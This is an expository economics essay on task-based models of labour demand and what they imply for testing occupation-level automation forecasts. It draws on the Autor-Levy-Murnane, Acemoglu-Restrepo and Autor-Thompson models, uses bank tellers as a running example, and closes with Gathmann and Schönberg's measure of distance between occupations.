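# Task-based models of labour demand as a test of occupation-level automation forecasts

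## Tasks, occupations and what a forecast of automation claims

In a task-based model of labour demand, employers need a set of tasks done and choose whether a person or a machine does each one. Economists have built such models since the late 1990s to explain how computers, robots and now generative AI affect employment and wages. Forecasters of automation have often instead given a whole occupation, such as bank teller or truck driver, a single score for the chance that machines could take it over.

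The best-known occupation-level forecast of automation is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). It gave each of 702 US occupations a probability of computerisation, extrapolating from expert judgements about 70 of them, and put about 47 percent of US employment at high risk.

Readers have since taken the 47 percent as a claim about what machines can do, what employers will do with them, or how many jobs will disappear. Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false.

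### A bank teller's work, task by task

A task, such as cashing a cheque or answering a question about an account, is a unit of work activity that produces output. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) uses this definition and distinguishes tasks from skills, which are the capabilities a worker brings to the tasks. A job is a position that one person fills with one employer. An occupation is a category of jobs in an official classification. The occupation of teller, for example, included about 339,200 people across the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

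Labour demand is the amount of work employers want to hire at a given wage. Employment also depends on how many people are willing to work at that wage. Still, a large fall in the demand for tellers should reduce their number, their pay, or both.

O\*NET OnLine lists 28 tasks for bank tellers. Some are mechanical, such as counting currency, sorting deposit slips, and computing interest and service charges. Others depend on dealing with people, such as resolving a discrepancy in a customer's account or selling a savings product. The survey answers in the same profile also show this mixture. Of the tellers and experts who answered, 76 percent rated repeating the same tasks as extremely important to the job, and 96 percent reported constant contact with others.

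Much of the research on automation relies on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and working conditions of each occupation. It covers 923 occupations in detail and holds more than 19,000 task statements, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*. Most task statements are specific to one occupation. The database links each statement to broader activities, 41 of them at the most general level, so that researchers can compare a teller with a cashier or a loan officer. It also records how important and how frequent job holders consider each task.

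Forecasts built on O\*NET share its limits. The database describes occupations rather than individual jobs, as the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) points out, so it cannot show that one teller spends the day at the counter and another spends it selling loans. Its task ratings also do not record the hours spent on each task, so a machine that could do half of a teller's 28 tasks might save a tenth of the teller's hours or most of them. *The O\*NET content model*, a review of the database, praises its scope and sampling but finds many of its survey items vague or too complex.

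Some task descriptions are also out of date. The teller profile that accompanied 2024 wage figures still included microfilm photography. The Department of Labor updates occupations in batches, and the August 2026 release brought new data from job holders and experts for 208 of them, according to O\*NET's *What's New?*. Differences between releases some years apart therefore reflect both real changes in work and when surveyors last collected the data.

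### Routine and non-routine tasks

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made task lists useful for studying computers by distinguishing routine tasks from non-routine ones. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), they called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. They took the underlying idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell".

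A task is routine in this sense if a programmer can spell out how to do it, however dull or easy people find it. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque without much effort, but both tasks were non-routine in 2003 because no programmer could spell out how people do them. Long division is routine, though most people find it harder. The three economists also divided tasks into manual and cognitive (handling information), and made a prediction for each of the four combinations.

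| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers replace much of the labour. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people. Computers make the workers more productive. |
| Manual | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers have little effect either way. |

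Codifiable tasks went to computers first because of how computers worked. A conventional computer carries out stored instructions quickly and exactly, and someone has to supply an instruction for every contingency. Autor, Levy and Murnane traced the principle back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. What changed in the twentieth century was the price: the real cost of computing power fell more than a trillion-fold. Their model puts this into one equation for output,

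$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta}\, L_N^{\beta},$$

where $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is non-routine labour and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine tasks in production. Computers and routine workers simply add together, so employers will pay for routine work only what a computer would charge for the same amount. When computing gets cheaper the routine wage falls in step, and some workers move to non-routine tasks, where pay has risen by comparison. The economy ends up with more routine tasks done and fewer people doing them. Perfect substitution is a simplification, and the authors needed only the weaker assumption that computers replace routine labour more easily than non-routine labour.

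A machine can take over a task without doing it the way a worker does. Autor and colleagues noted that the cash machine had replaced many of a bank teller's functions, although it could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation while counting out the notes. Engineers can also change the surroundings until a task becomes routine, as they do on an assembly line. An expert who asks whether a machine could do a job the way a person does may therefore underestimate how much of the job can be automated.

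To test the model, the three economists matched the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O\*NET's predecessor, to employment records from 1960 to 1998. They scored each kind of task on a percentile scale whose average in 1960 was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, routine cognitive tasks lost 8.7 points and routine manual tasks 4.3, while non-routine analytic tasks gained 6.8 and non-routine interactive tasks 11.5. The shift was strongest in industries that computerised quickly. In the 1960s, before computers had spread, the same comparison across industries showed small, statistically insignificant differences.

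The same paper contains an early form of the routine task intensity index, which measures how far work consists of rule-following tasks. This version is routine task input in 1960 as a percentage of all task input, calculated for each of 140 industries. An industry that scored ten points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997. The model predicted a relationship in this direction, but the index accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries.

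Later researchers mostly compute the index for occupations. In the form that Autor and the economist David Dorn made standard, it is

$$\mathrm{RTI} = \ln R - \ln M - \ln A,$$

where $R$ is an occupation's routine input, $M$ its non-routine manual input and $A$ its abstract input, meaning the analytic and interactive tasks together. A high value marks an occupation that conventional software and industrial machinery could reach. Nothing in the formula measures whether any employer has bought the software.

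The index also applies poorly to newer technology. Generative AI learns implicit rules from very large amounts of data, so nobody has to write the rules down first. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the split between routine and non-routine tasks is no longer enough to judge which work generative AI affects. Legal writing, which the 2003 table puts among the tasks that computers would only support, is an obvious example. The task framework still applies, since an occupation is still a bundle of tasks, but the tasks have to be sorted again into those a machine can do and those it cannot.

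### Machines that take tasks and workers who carry skills

The 2003 model combines all routine work into a single input. Daron Acemoglu, first with Autor and then with Pascual Restrepo, developed models that treat each task separately. In the version that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe, a firm assigns each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, and cannot sell the product until every task is done. On a car assembly line, for example, more welding cannot make up for missing brakes. So when a machine takes over one task, the employer still needs someone to do the rest. Acemoglu and Restrepo also allowed for new tasks that people do better than machines, which led them to separate the displacement, productivity and reinstatement effects of automation on labour demand.

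In *How General is Human Capital* (2008), Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg used the same picture of an occupation to study how much of what people learn at work stays useful when they change occupation. In their model, each occupation gives a different weight to each task. Accounting relies more on analytical tasks, baking relies more on manual ones, and a musician's work combines the two about equally. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker keeps more of the old skill than one who becomes a baker. Gathmann and Schönberg turned that intuition into a measure of distance between occupations and applied it to German work histories.

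Their model does not include automation. Workers change occupation because they find a better match or because another occupation pays more for what they know, and technology does not change the tasks in each occupation. The model is therefore not evidence for or against the 47 percent estimate. It is relevant to what happens to workers after their jobs are automated. If a bank closes its counters, the pay a teller can expect elsewhere depends partly on how similar the next occupation is to the old one.

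### From feasibility to employment

Before a machine can change the number of tellers, it has to be able to do tellers' tasks, employers have to adopt it, and they have to reassign tasks between the machine and the staff. Employment may then rise or fall.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the forecasting literature, notes that Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers whether occupations could be fully automated, and concentrated on technical feasibility rather than on whether anyone would automate them. Later exposure scores, which rate how far a technology could perform or speed up an occupation's tasks, also measure technical feasibility. So do recalculations of the forecast from worker surveys, although they improve on it by replacing the official description of an occupation with what individual workers report doing. Epoch AI adds that many of these measures blur full automation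 of a task with partial automation, where the worker keeps the task and finishes it faster. The two have very different effects on labour demand.

Adoption can trail feasibility by decades. American banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s but began to add them rapidly only in the mid-1990s, according to ATM Marketplace, a trade publication. Cost, regulation and customers' habits all affect adoption, and the data on it are poor. *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, a report commissioned by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that no statistical office in the United States or abroad collected everything needed to trace the effects of AI and automation on work.

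Reassignment of tasks happens within occupations, so counting job titles does not reveal it. When cash machines took over much of the cash handling, bank tellers moved towards customer service but kept the same title. Observing such changes requires descriptions of the same occupation at different dates, which Autor and colleagues had for 1977 and 1991. Their task measures explained about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of the explained shift came from task changes within nominally identical occupations.

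Employment records measure the final step in an automation forecast, the change in jobs, which can differ greatly from the first, the automation of tasks. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Yet the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although their share of all workers fell, as the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016) reports from work by the economist James Bessen. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them. An article carried by the World Economic Forum (2016) cites a more extreme case from nineteenth-century weaving, where machines automated 98 percent of the labour in a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers still grew because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities.

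Employment records have the opposite weakness to expert judgement. They show what happened to employment but not why, since a fall may come from machines, imports or changes in what customers want. Economic theory gives the conditions under which automating a task lowers demand for labour. Simulations assume that machines take over certain tasks and compute where the affected workers might go.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when someone checks it. Branch numbers peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023, according to the Richmond Fed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects that number to drop by another 13 percent by 2035. It gives online banking as a main reason, including mobile apps that let customers deposit cheques themselves. The teller counts for 2010 and 2025 come from different compilations,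 but the gap between them is too wide for that to explain. A 1980 forecast that bank tellers would disappear would have looked wrong for thirty years and then increasingly right, partly because of a technology that did not exist in 1980.

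## Economic theory: how automating tasks changes the demand for labour

Automation affected bank tellers in two ways. Machines took over some of their work, and lower costs brought the banks more business. Task-based models include both effects. The usual starting point is Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which shows how large the cost saving must be to outweigh the loss of tasks.

### Tasks on a line

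In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) model production as a set of tasks. Making and selling a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. They arrange the tasks along a line from $N-1$ to $N$, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines. Machines can do every task up to a point $I$, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. The model assumes that machines are cheaper for every task they can do, so firms always use them for those tasks.

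That assumption can understate the cost of using machines. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) point out in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* that an AI system that is cheap to run can still cost more than an employee once a firm allows for errors, legal compliance and damage to its reputation.

Automation raises $I$. Inventing a new task that people do better than machines raises $N$. The line always has length 1, so each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom that a machine was already doing.

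The elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, measures how readily producers use more of a task when it becomes cheaper. In the simplest case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, $\sigma$ is 1 and producers spend the same fraction of their income on each task whatever it costs. Labour's share of output then equals the length of the line that people occupy:

$$s_L = \frac{WL}{Y} = N - I,$$

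where $W$ is the wage, $L$ the number of workers and $Y$ the value of output. If people do 60 percent of the tasks, they receive 60 percent of the income. The wage bill, $WL$, is therefore $Y(N-I)$. Acemoglu and Restrepo use it as their measure of labour demand, and a change in it can appear as a change in pay, in jobs or in both.

If the numbers of workers and machines stay fixed, a small increase in $I$ changes the wage bill by

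$$\frac{d\ln (WL)}{dI} = \ln\frac{c_L}{c_K} - \frac{1}{N-I},$$

where $c_L$ is the cost of having a worker do the next task on the line and $c_K$ is the cost of having a machine do it. The term $1/(N-I)$ is the displacement effect. It grows as people's part of the line shrinks, because losing the same slice then takes away a larger proportion of their work.

The logarithm is the productivity effect. Since spending on each task is fixed, halving a task's unit cost doubles its output, and total output rises accordingly. The workers released from the task move to the remaining human tasks, while the machines spread more thinly over theirs. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the gain in the human tasks and the loss in the machines' tasks cancel, leaving only the cost saving.

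Suppose automation lowers labour's share from 0.60 to 0.55. With the same number of workers, output per worker has to rise by about 9 percent (0.60 divided by 0.55) to keep wages level. To raise output that much, machines would have to do the newly automated tasks at, on average, less than a fifth of what workers cost. If they only halve the cost of those tasks, output rises by about 3.5 percent and wages fall by about 5 percent.

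Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry less about highly productive machines than about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace workers but save little money. They suggest automated customer service as an example, because it replaced human agents and most people consider it poor. Replacing workers saves more where they are scarce and expensive, which may be why automation seems to have been better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing, than in the United States.

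These figures hold the stock of machines fixed, but cheaper production encourages firms to install more. If firms can get as many machines as they want at an unchanged price, the same halving of costs raises output per worker by about 16 percent and wages by about 6 percent. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) prove in *Tasks at work* that automation always raises the average wage when markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant and the supply of machines is unlimited at a fixed price.

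Their model has many groups of workers with different skills, and a group whose tasks are automated can end up with lower real pay while everyone else gains. They tested this on 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the country. Between 1980 and 2016, when a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by about 12 percent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2 percent.

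### New tasks

New tasks, by contrast, always raise labour demand in the model. When $N$ rises, the term $1/(N-I)$ enters with a plus sign, which is the reinstatement effect. Costs also fall, because firms take up a new task only if it is profitable. If $I$ and $N$ both rise by 0.05, labour's share stays at 0.60 and wages grow as fast as output per worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo's examples of new tasks include software development, database design and computer security.

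Most of these results survive outside the Cobb-Douglas case. The general formula for labour's share is

$$s_L = \left[1 + \frac{1-\Gamma}{\Gamma}\left(\frac{r}{w}\right)^{1-\sigma}\right]^{-1},$$

where $w$ and $r$ are the prices of labour and of machines, each adjusted for productivity, and $\Gamma$ is the share of tasks that people do, with a similar adjustment. When $\sigma$ is 1 the price term disappears and $\Gamma$ is simply $N-I$. Automation lowers $\Gamma$ and so lowers labour's share whatever the value of $\sigma$. A better machine for a task that machines already do leaves $\Gamma$ alone. It changes labour's share only through prices, and usually raises the demand for labour.

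Acemoglu and Restrepo used this formula, with $\sigma$ set at 0.8, to break down the growth of the American wage bill per head. From 1947 to 1987 displacement reduced labour demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent, so the two almost cancelled. From 1987 to 2017 displacement grew to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement shrank to 0.35 percent. Productivity also grew more slowly, and the growth of the wage bill per head fell from 2.5 to 1.33 percent a year.

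These are indirect estimates. The two economists estimated how much of each industry's change in labour share came from wages and machine prices, then counted any unexplained fall as displacement and any unexplained rise as reinstatement. A fall caused by weaker unions or by firms gaining more power over prices would therefore be counted as displacement. However, they found that the estimates correlate with separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries.

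### What workers do with the time a machine frees

A model that places tasks along a line does not include occupations. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, adds them by treating each occupation as a bundle of tasks. Occupations that lose more of their tasks to machines then lose more of their share of the employer's wage bill. Occupation-level forecasts rely on similar reasoning, but it leaves out what happens to the time that automation frees. When a bank teller no longer counts cash, the effect on the job depends on how the bank uses the freed hours.

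A common way to model the bundle is to write the output of an occupation as a constant-elasticity combination of its tasks. In the form that Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, use, it is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \theta_i^{1/\rho}\, y_i^{(\rho-1)/\rho}\right)^{\rho/(\rho-1)},$$

where $y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, $\theta_i$ is its weight in the job, and $\rho$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks within the occupation. If $\rho$ is below 1 the tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is little use without more of the others. If $\rho$ is above 1 they are substitutes.

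An employer who wants the most output from a worker's day will give task $i$ the fraction

$$\ell_i = \frac{\theta_i a_i^{\rho-1}}{\sum_{k} \theta_k a_k^{\rho-1}},$$

where $a_i$ is the worker's productivity in the task and the sum runs over the tasks that people still do. When a machine takes over a task, that task drops out of the sum and its hours go to the others in proportion to the time they already had. Suppose a teller spends 40 percent of the day on cash, 36 percent on customers' questions and 24 percent on selling. After a machine takes over the cash, the teller spends 60 percent of the day on questions and 40 percent on selling.

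The value of $\rho$ matters when a tool speeds up a task without taking it over. Suppose a worker divides the day equally between two tasks, and a tool doubles the speed of one. If the tasks are complements with $\rho = 0.5$, the faster task now takes 41 percent of the day, because the slower one limits output. If they are substitutes with $\rho = 2$, it takes 67 percent, because the employer wants more of the task the worker now does faster.

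Whether tasks are complements or substitutes also matters after a machine has taken over one of them and keeps getting cheaper. If they are complements, the automated task becomes a shrinking fraction of the cost of the service, and most of the revenue goes to the people doing the rest. If they are substitutes, the employer buys more and more of the machine's output in place of human work, and the workers' share of revenue falls.

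Complements also limit the gain in output per worker. If the tasks must go together in fixed proportions ($\rho$ close to 0), a machine that takes over 40 percent of the hours can raise output per worker by at most two thirds, and one that takes over 90 percent can raise it to at most ten times its old level.

How automation is spread over the tasks therefore matters as much as its average amount. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) show in a similar model that demand for an occupation falls when the average exposure of its tasks rises. For the same average exposure, demand rises when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can then move to the others.

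### The O-ring argument

Some economists think that complementarity inside a job is even stronger than this. They draw on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the qualities of the tasks in a production process are multiplied together, so one bad task ruins the result. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is only mostly on the beat.

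Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. Suppose a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the fraction of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. A worker who spends half the day on each task produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.5, the same as the worker's, the worker can spend the whole day on the other task, which raises its quality to 1 and doubles output to 0.5. Even a machine with a quality of 0.3, worse than the worker's, would raise output to 0.3.

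When a firm automates some of a job's tasks, the remaining human task becomes more valuable because everything else now depends on it. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. One example in Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* is a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans and has more time for difficult diagnoses. The mechanism also makes adoption uneven, because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. A firm may therefore wait and then automate several tasks together.

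The argument holds only if extra time improves the remaining task, which is plausible for a diagnosis and less so for stamping forms. It no longer applies once a machine takes over the last task, because the worker then has nothing left to spend the time on. It also concerns the value each worker produces, which can rise while employment falls. If each lawyer does twice as much useful work and clients want the same total amount, law firms need half as many lawyers.

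In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the optimistic version, in which AI automates 90 percent of a job and "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies that lawyers in that position might instead have less work to do. The outcome depends largely on how much more customers buy.

### A worked example

Suppose a unit of some service takes 10 hours of work at 30 dollars an hour, so it costs 300 dollars. A machine then takes over 4 of those hours at a cost of 20 dollars per unit. The remaining 6 hours of work cost 180 dollars, so the unit now costs 200 dollars in total. Assume that wages stay the same and that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers.

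The price has fallen by a third, and customers buy more. The elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, measures how much more: at an elasticity of 1 they spend the same total as before, and above 1 they spend more. If this elasticity is constant, hours of work change by the factor

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = \frac{6}{10}\left(\frac{300}{200}\right)^{\varepsilon}.$$

Employment falls by about 27 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 10 percent at 1, stays level at about 1.26, and rises by 35 percent at 2. The machine, the tasks it takes over and the share of hours it replaces are the same in every case.

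Changing the other assumptions moves the results as well.

| Variation | New price per unit | Employment at $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 | At $\varepsilon$ = 1 | At $\varepsilon$ = 2 | Break-even $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $200 | −27% | −10% | +35% | 1.26 |
| Firms pass on only half the saving | $250 | −34% | −28% | −14% | 2.80 |
| Pay for the remaining work rises to $35 an hour | $230 | −31% | −22% | +2% | 1.92 |
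| The machine costs $100 per unit | $280 | −38% | −36% | −31% | 7.40 |
| A $45 machine takes over 9 of the 10 hours | $75 | −80% | −60% | +60% | 1.66 |

The 100-dollar machine is a so-so technology. It replaces the same 4 hours as the 20-dollar machine, but the price barely falls, so almost no plausible rise in demand could make up for the lost hours. The 9-hour machine resembles Amodei's 90 percent case. An exposure score would rate this job as far more exposed than the original one, yet employment falls by 60 percent if the elasticity of demand is 1 and rises by 60 percent if it is 2.

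Restrepo gives a general version of the calculation for a firm that automates while its competitors do not:

$$\Delta \ln L = (\varepsilon - \rho)\,\Delta \ln(\text{productivity}) - \text{displacement}.$$

The worked example assumes fixed proportions, so $\rho$ is 0. If the firm can substitute automated tasks for human ones, $\rho$ is higher and each extra customer brings less work for people. With $\rho$ at 0.5 and the same fall in cost, the break-even elasticity rises from 1.26 to 1.76.

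The example treats the firm's labour hours as interchangeable and the wage as given. Both assumptions are doubtful if the machine changes who can do the remaining work.

### Expertise, and who can still do the job

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two office jobs. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and computed prices. Software took over many routine tasks in both jobs, so they would score similarly on a measure of automatable tasks. Yet between 1980 and 2018 the two occupations moved in opposite directions.

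| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The two authors explain the difference by which tasks the software left to people. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, which takes training, and lost mostly simple bookkeeping. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required some training and kept counting, stocking and weighing. Workers must be able to do all of an occupation's remaining human tasks, so the hardest one limits who can enter. When software removes an occupation's expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. When it removes the inexpert tasks, fewer people qualify, so employment falls and pay rises.

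Autor and Thompson matched official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 by similarity of meaning to identify the tasks that each of 303 occupations had lost, kept or gained. They scored the expertise of a task by how rare and specialised its words are. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to gain pay and lose employment, while those that lost expert tasks tended to lose pay and gain employment. Separately, occupations grew when their number of tasks rose and shrank when it fell.

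Demand could also explain part of the pattern. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that demand for an occupation's output is elastic, and they acknowledge that employers may have had all the bookkeeping they needed. Falling demand on its own would normally push pay down, so the large rise in accounting clerks' pay supports their explanation. This evidence is not conclusive, because average pay also rises when the lowest-paid clerks leave.

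Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the same argument to AI in *Beyond Job Displacement*. AI could raise the barriers to some elite occupations while opening others to many more people. Which of these happens to a given occupation depends on which of its tasks AI takes over.

### Where the theorists disagree

In the models of Acemoglu and colleagues, firms assign each task separately to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Autor and Thompson instead bundle tasks into occupations, so a professor files travel receipts even though many people could do it for less. The two approaches appear to give conflicting results. In the first, automation lowers both the pay and the hours of the workers it affects, whereas in the second, pay and employment often move in opposite directions.

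Acemoglu and colleagues follow groups of people, such as men without a college degree, through whatever jobs they hold, whereas Autor and Thompson follow occupations, whoever holds them. This difference explains much of the conflict between their results. A bookkeeper who loses the job and takes a worse one lowers the average pay of their demographic group but may raise the average pay of bookkeepers. Autor and Thompson also find, separately, that occupations that lose tasks shrink, which agrees with Acemoglu and colleagues.

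In the worked example, the elasticity of demand determines whether employment rises or falls. Restrepo thinks this emphasis is misplaced when the question is total employment, because a firm that wins customers through automation mostly takes them from other firms. He argues that the effect on the whole economy depends on how the productivity gain compares with the displacement, and on how easily workers move to other tasks. Both positions can be right, because elasticity matters for forecasting employment in a single occupation, such as tellers, but much less for forecasting total employment.

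A tool that helps workers without replacing them may not raise their pay. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when tasks are complements, making workers more productive at their existing tasks can lower their wages, because the price of what they produce falls as they produce more of it. Most of the benefit then goes to other workers. This is the reverse of the O-ring case, in which machines do more of the surrounding work and the human task becomes scarcer.

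Other theorists object to treating the bundle of tasks in a job as fixed. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) models firms that redraw jobs after automation. A hospital that uses AI to read images could have the radiologist supervise the system, or hire a specialist to do that and leave the radiologist to advise other doctors. Gans shows that a study that ignores such changes can get even the sign of AI's effect on wages wrong. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) add that firms may give AI a whole run of adjacent steps, including some that a person would do better, to avoid handing the work back and forth.

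### Consequences for testing a forecast

If machines do every task in an occupation and every employer uses them, employment in the occupation falls to zero whatever the elasticity of demand. Frey and Osborne's automation probability refers to this case, but in most occupations machines have so far replaced people in only some tasks. If people still do even a tenth of the work, a score for automatable tasks does not determine whether employment rises or falls.

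Comparing the scores with later employment therefore also tests an assumption about demand. If high-scoring occupations did not shrink, the judgement about what machines could do may still have been sound, because customers may have bought enough extra output to make up for the lost hours.

Changes in pay also help show why employment changed. If both employment and pay fall in an occupation, demand for its work has probably fallen. If employment falls while pay rises, as happened with accounting clerks, machines may have taken over the simple tasks and left the difficult ones. Rising employment with falling pay suggests that the job has become easier to enter.

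Occupations with low scores also make an imperfect comparison group. When machines take over one group's tasks, its members look for other work and compete with the people who already do it, which lowers pay for that work too. Acemoglu and colleagues call these changes ripple effects. They are strongest between groups of workers who can do each other's tasks, so tracing them between occupations requires a measure of how similar the occupations' tasks are.

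## Work histories: Gathmann and Schönberg's distance between occupations

Gathmann and Schönberg built their measure of similarity between occupations to study how far skill carries over from one occupation to another. Economists had mostly treated skill as either general, like schooling, which is useful in any job, or specific, which loses all its value when the worker leaves a firm or an occupation. Gathmann and Schönberg proposed an intermediate kind, task-specific human capital, which workers gain on the job and which keeps its value in occupations with similar tasks. They circulated a full draft in August 2008 and published the article in 2010.

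### Skill as a weighted sum

The simplest version of the model has two tasks, analytical and manual, and each worker has some skill in both. Occupation $o$ gives the analytical task a weight $\omega_o$ between 0 and 1, and gives the manual task the rest. The productivity of worker $i$ in that occupation, in logarithms, is

$$\ln S_{io} = \omega_o\, T_i^A + (1-\omega_o)\, T_i^M,$$

where $T_i^A$ and $T_i^M$ are the worker's analytical and manual skill. Suppose these are 1.0 and 0.4. In an accounting job with an analytical weight of 0.9 the sum is 0.94, and in a bakery with a weight of 0.1 it is 0.46, so the worker is about 60 percent more productive as an accountant. The worker's skills are the same in both jobs, and only the weights differ.

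The distance between two occupations in this version is the difference between their weights, which is 0.8 for the accounting job and the bakery. Gathmann and Schönberg assume that workers who change occupation keep a fraction of their acquired skill equal to one minus the distance. A worker who moves from an occupation with a weight of 0.75 to one with a weight of 0.5 keeps 75 percent of it, and a worker who moves from a purely analytical occupation to a purely manual one keeps none. This rule reduces a whole career to a single number, so they don't have to estimate how good each worker is at each task.

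Workers in the model choose the occupation where they expect to earn the most, which implies three predictions that can be tested against work histories. Workers who change occupation should move to one close to their old one more often than they would by chance. Distant moves should become rarer as a career goes on, because experienced workers have more skill to lose and have had time to find an occupation that suits them. The old wage should also predict the new wage better after a short move than after a distant one.

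### The wage equation

Gathmann and Schönberg separate three kinds of human capital in one equation for the wage of worker $i$ in occupation $o$ at time $t$:

$$\ln w_{iot} = p_o + \gamma_1 \mathrm{Exp}_{it} + \gamma_2 \mathrm{OT}_{iot} + \gamma_3 \mathrm{TT}_{iot} + m_{io} + u_{iot}.$$

$p_o$ is what the market pays for skill in the occupation. $\mathrm{Exp}$ is years of work in any job and stands for general human capital. $\mathrm{OT}$ is years in the present occupation. $\mathrm{TT}$, or task tenure, is years in all occupations, with less weight on those whose tasks differ more from the present one's. $m_{io}$ is how well the worker initially suited the occupation, which no data set records, and $u_{iot}$ covers everything else. The three returns, $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_3$, can differ between occupations, and Gathmann and Schönberg estimate their averages.

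In this equation, a worker with one year in an occupation who moves to an almost identical one loses $\gamma_2$, the part of the skill that is tied to the occupation itself. The same worker loses $\gamma_2 + \gamma_3$ in the most distant move possible, where none of the task-specific skill carries over, and $\gamma_2 + 0.5\gamma_3$ if half of it does. The worker keeps the return to general experience in every case.

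### From a task survey to a distance

To measure what people do in each occupation, Gathmann and Schönberg used a German survey of about 30,000 employees, which two federal institutes ran in 1979, 1985, 1991/92 and 1998/99. Employees reported which of 19 tasks they performed, such as repairing, bookkeeping, selling or teaching others. Among teachers, 91 percent taught or trained others and 2 percent manufactured or installed things. Among bakers, 34 percent trained others and 88 percent manufactured.

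For each of 64 occupations, the shares of workers performing the 19 tasks form a list of 19 numbers, $q_{o1}$ to $q_{o19}$. The distance between occupations $o$ and $o'$ is

$$d(o,o') = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j} q_{oj}\, q_{o'j}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j} q_{oj}^2 \;\sum_{j} q_{o'j}^2}}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors with one entry per task. The distance is 0 when two occupations use the tasks in the same proportions and 1 when they have no task in common.

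Suppose a survey covered only three tasks: serving customers, keeping records and moving goods. In occupation A, 90 percent of workers serve customers, 30 percent keep records and 20 percent move goods, which gives the list (0.9, 0.3, 0.2). Occupation B has (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), and occupation C, which might be a warehouse job, has (0.1, 0.5, 0.9). For A and B, the top of the fraction is 0.72 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.88. The squares add up to 0.94 for A and 0.84 for B, and the bottom is the square root of their product, 0.889. The cosine is therefore 0.99 and the distance is about 0.01. For A and C, the top is 0.42 and the bottom is 1.003, so the distance is about 0.58.

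Among the real occupations, paper processing and printing were the closest pair, at 0.002. Bankers, the category that best matches bank tellers, and unskilled construction workers were the furthest apart, at 0.939. The most common move among men without vocational training was between truck driver and warehouse keeper, which are 0.029 apart. Among university graduates it was between engineering and chemistry or physics, at 0.037.

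Two features of the measure affect how reliable these distances are. The survey recorded whether a person performed a task and which task was the main one, but not how long each took, so someone who sells for an hour a week counts the same as someone who sells all day. The distances also depend on how finely tasks are divided. Merging the 19 tasks into analytical, manual and interactive groups reduces the distance between bankers and unskilled construction workers from 0.94 to about 0.45, based on the shares in the 2008 draft's appendix. Gathmann and Schönberg found similar patterns in moves and wages with either version, but a forecaster who quotes a single distance should know which task list was used.

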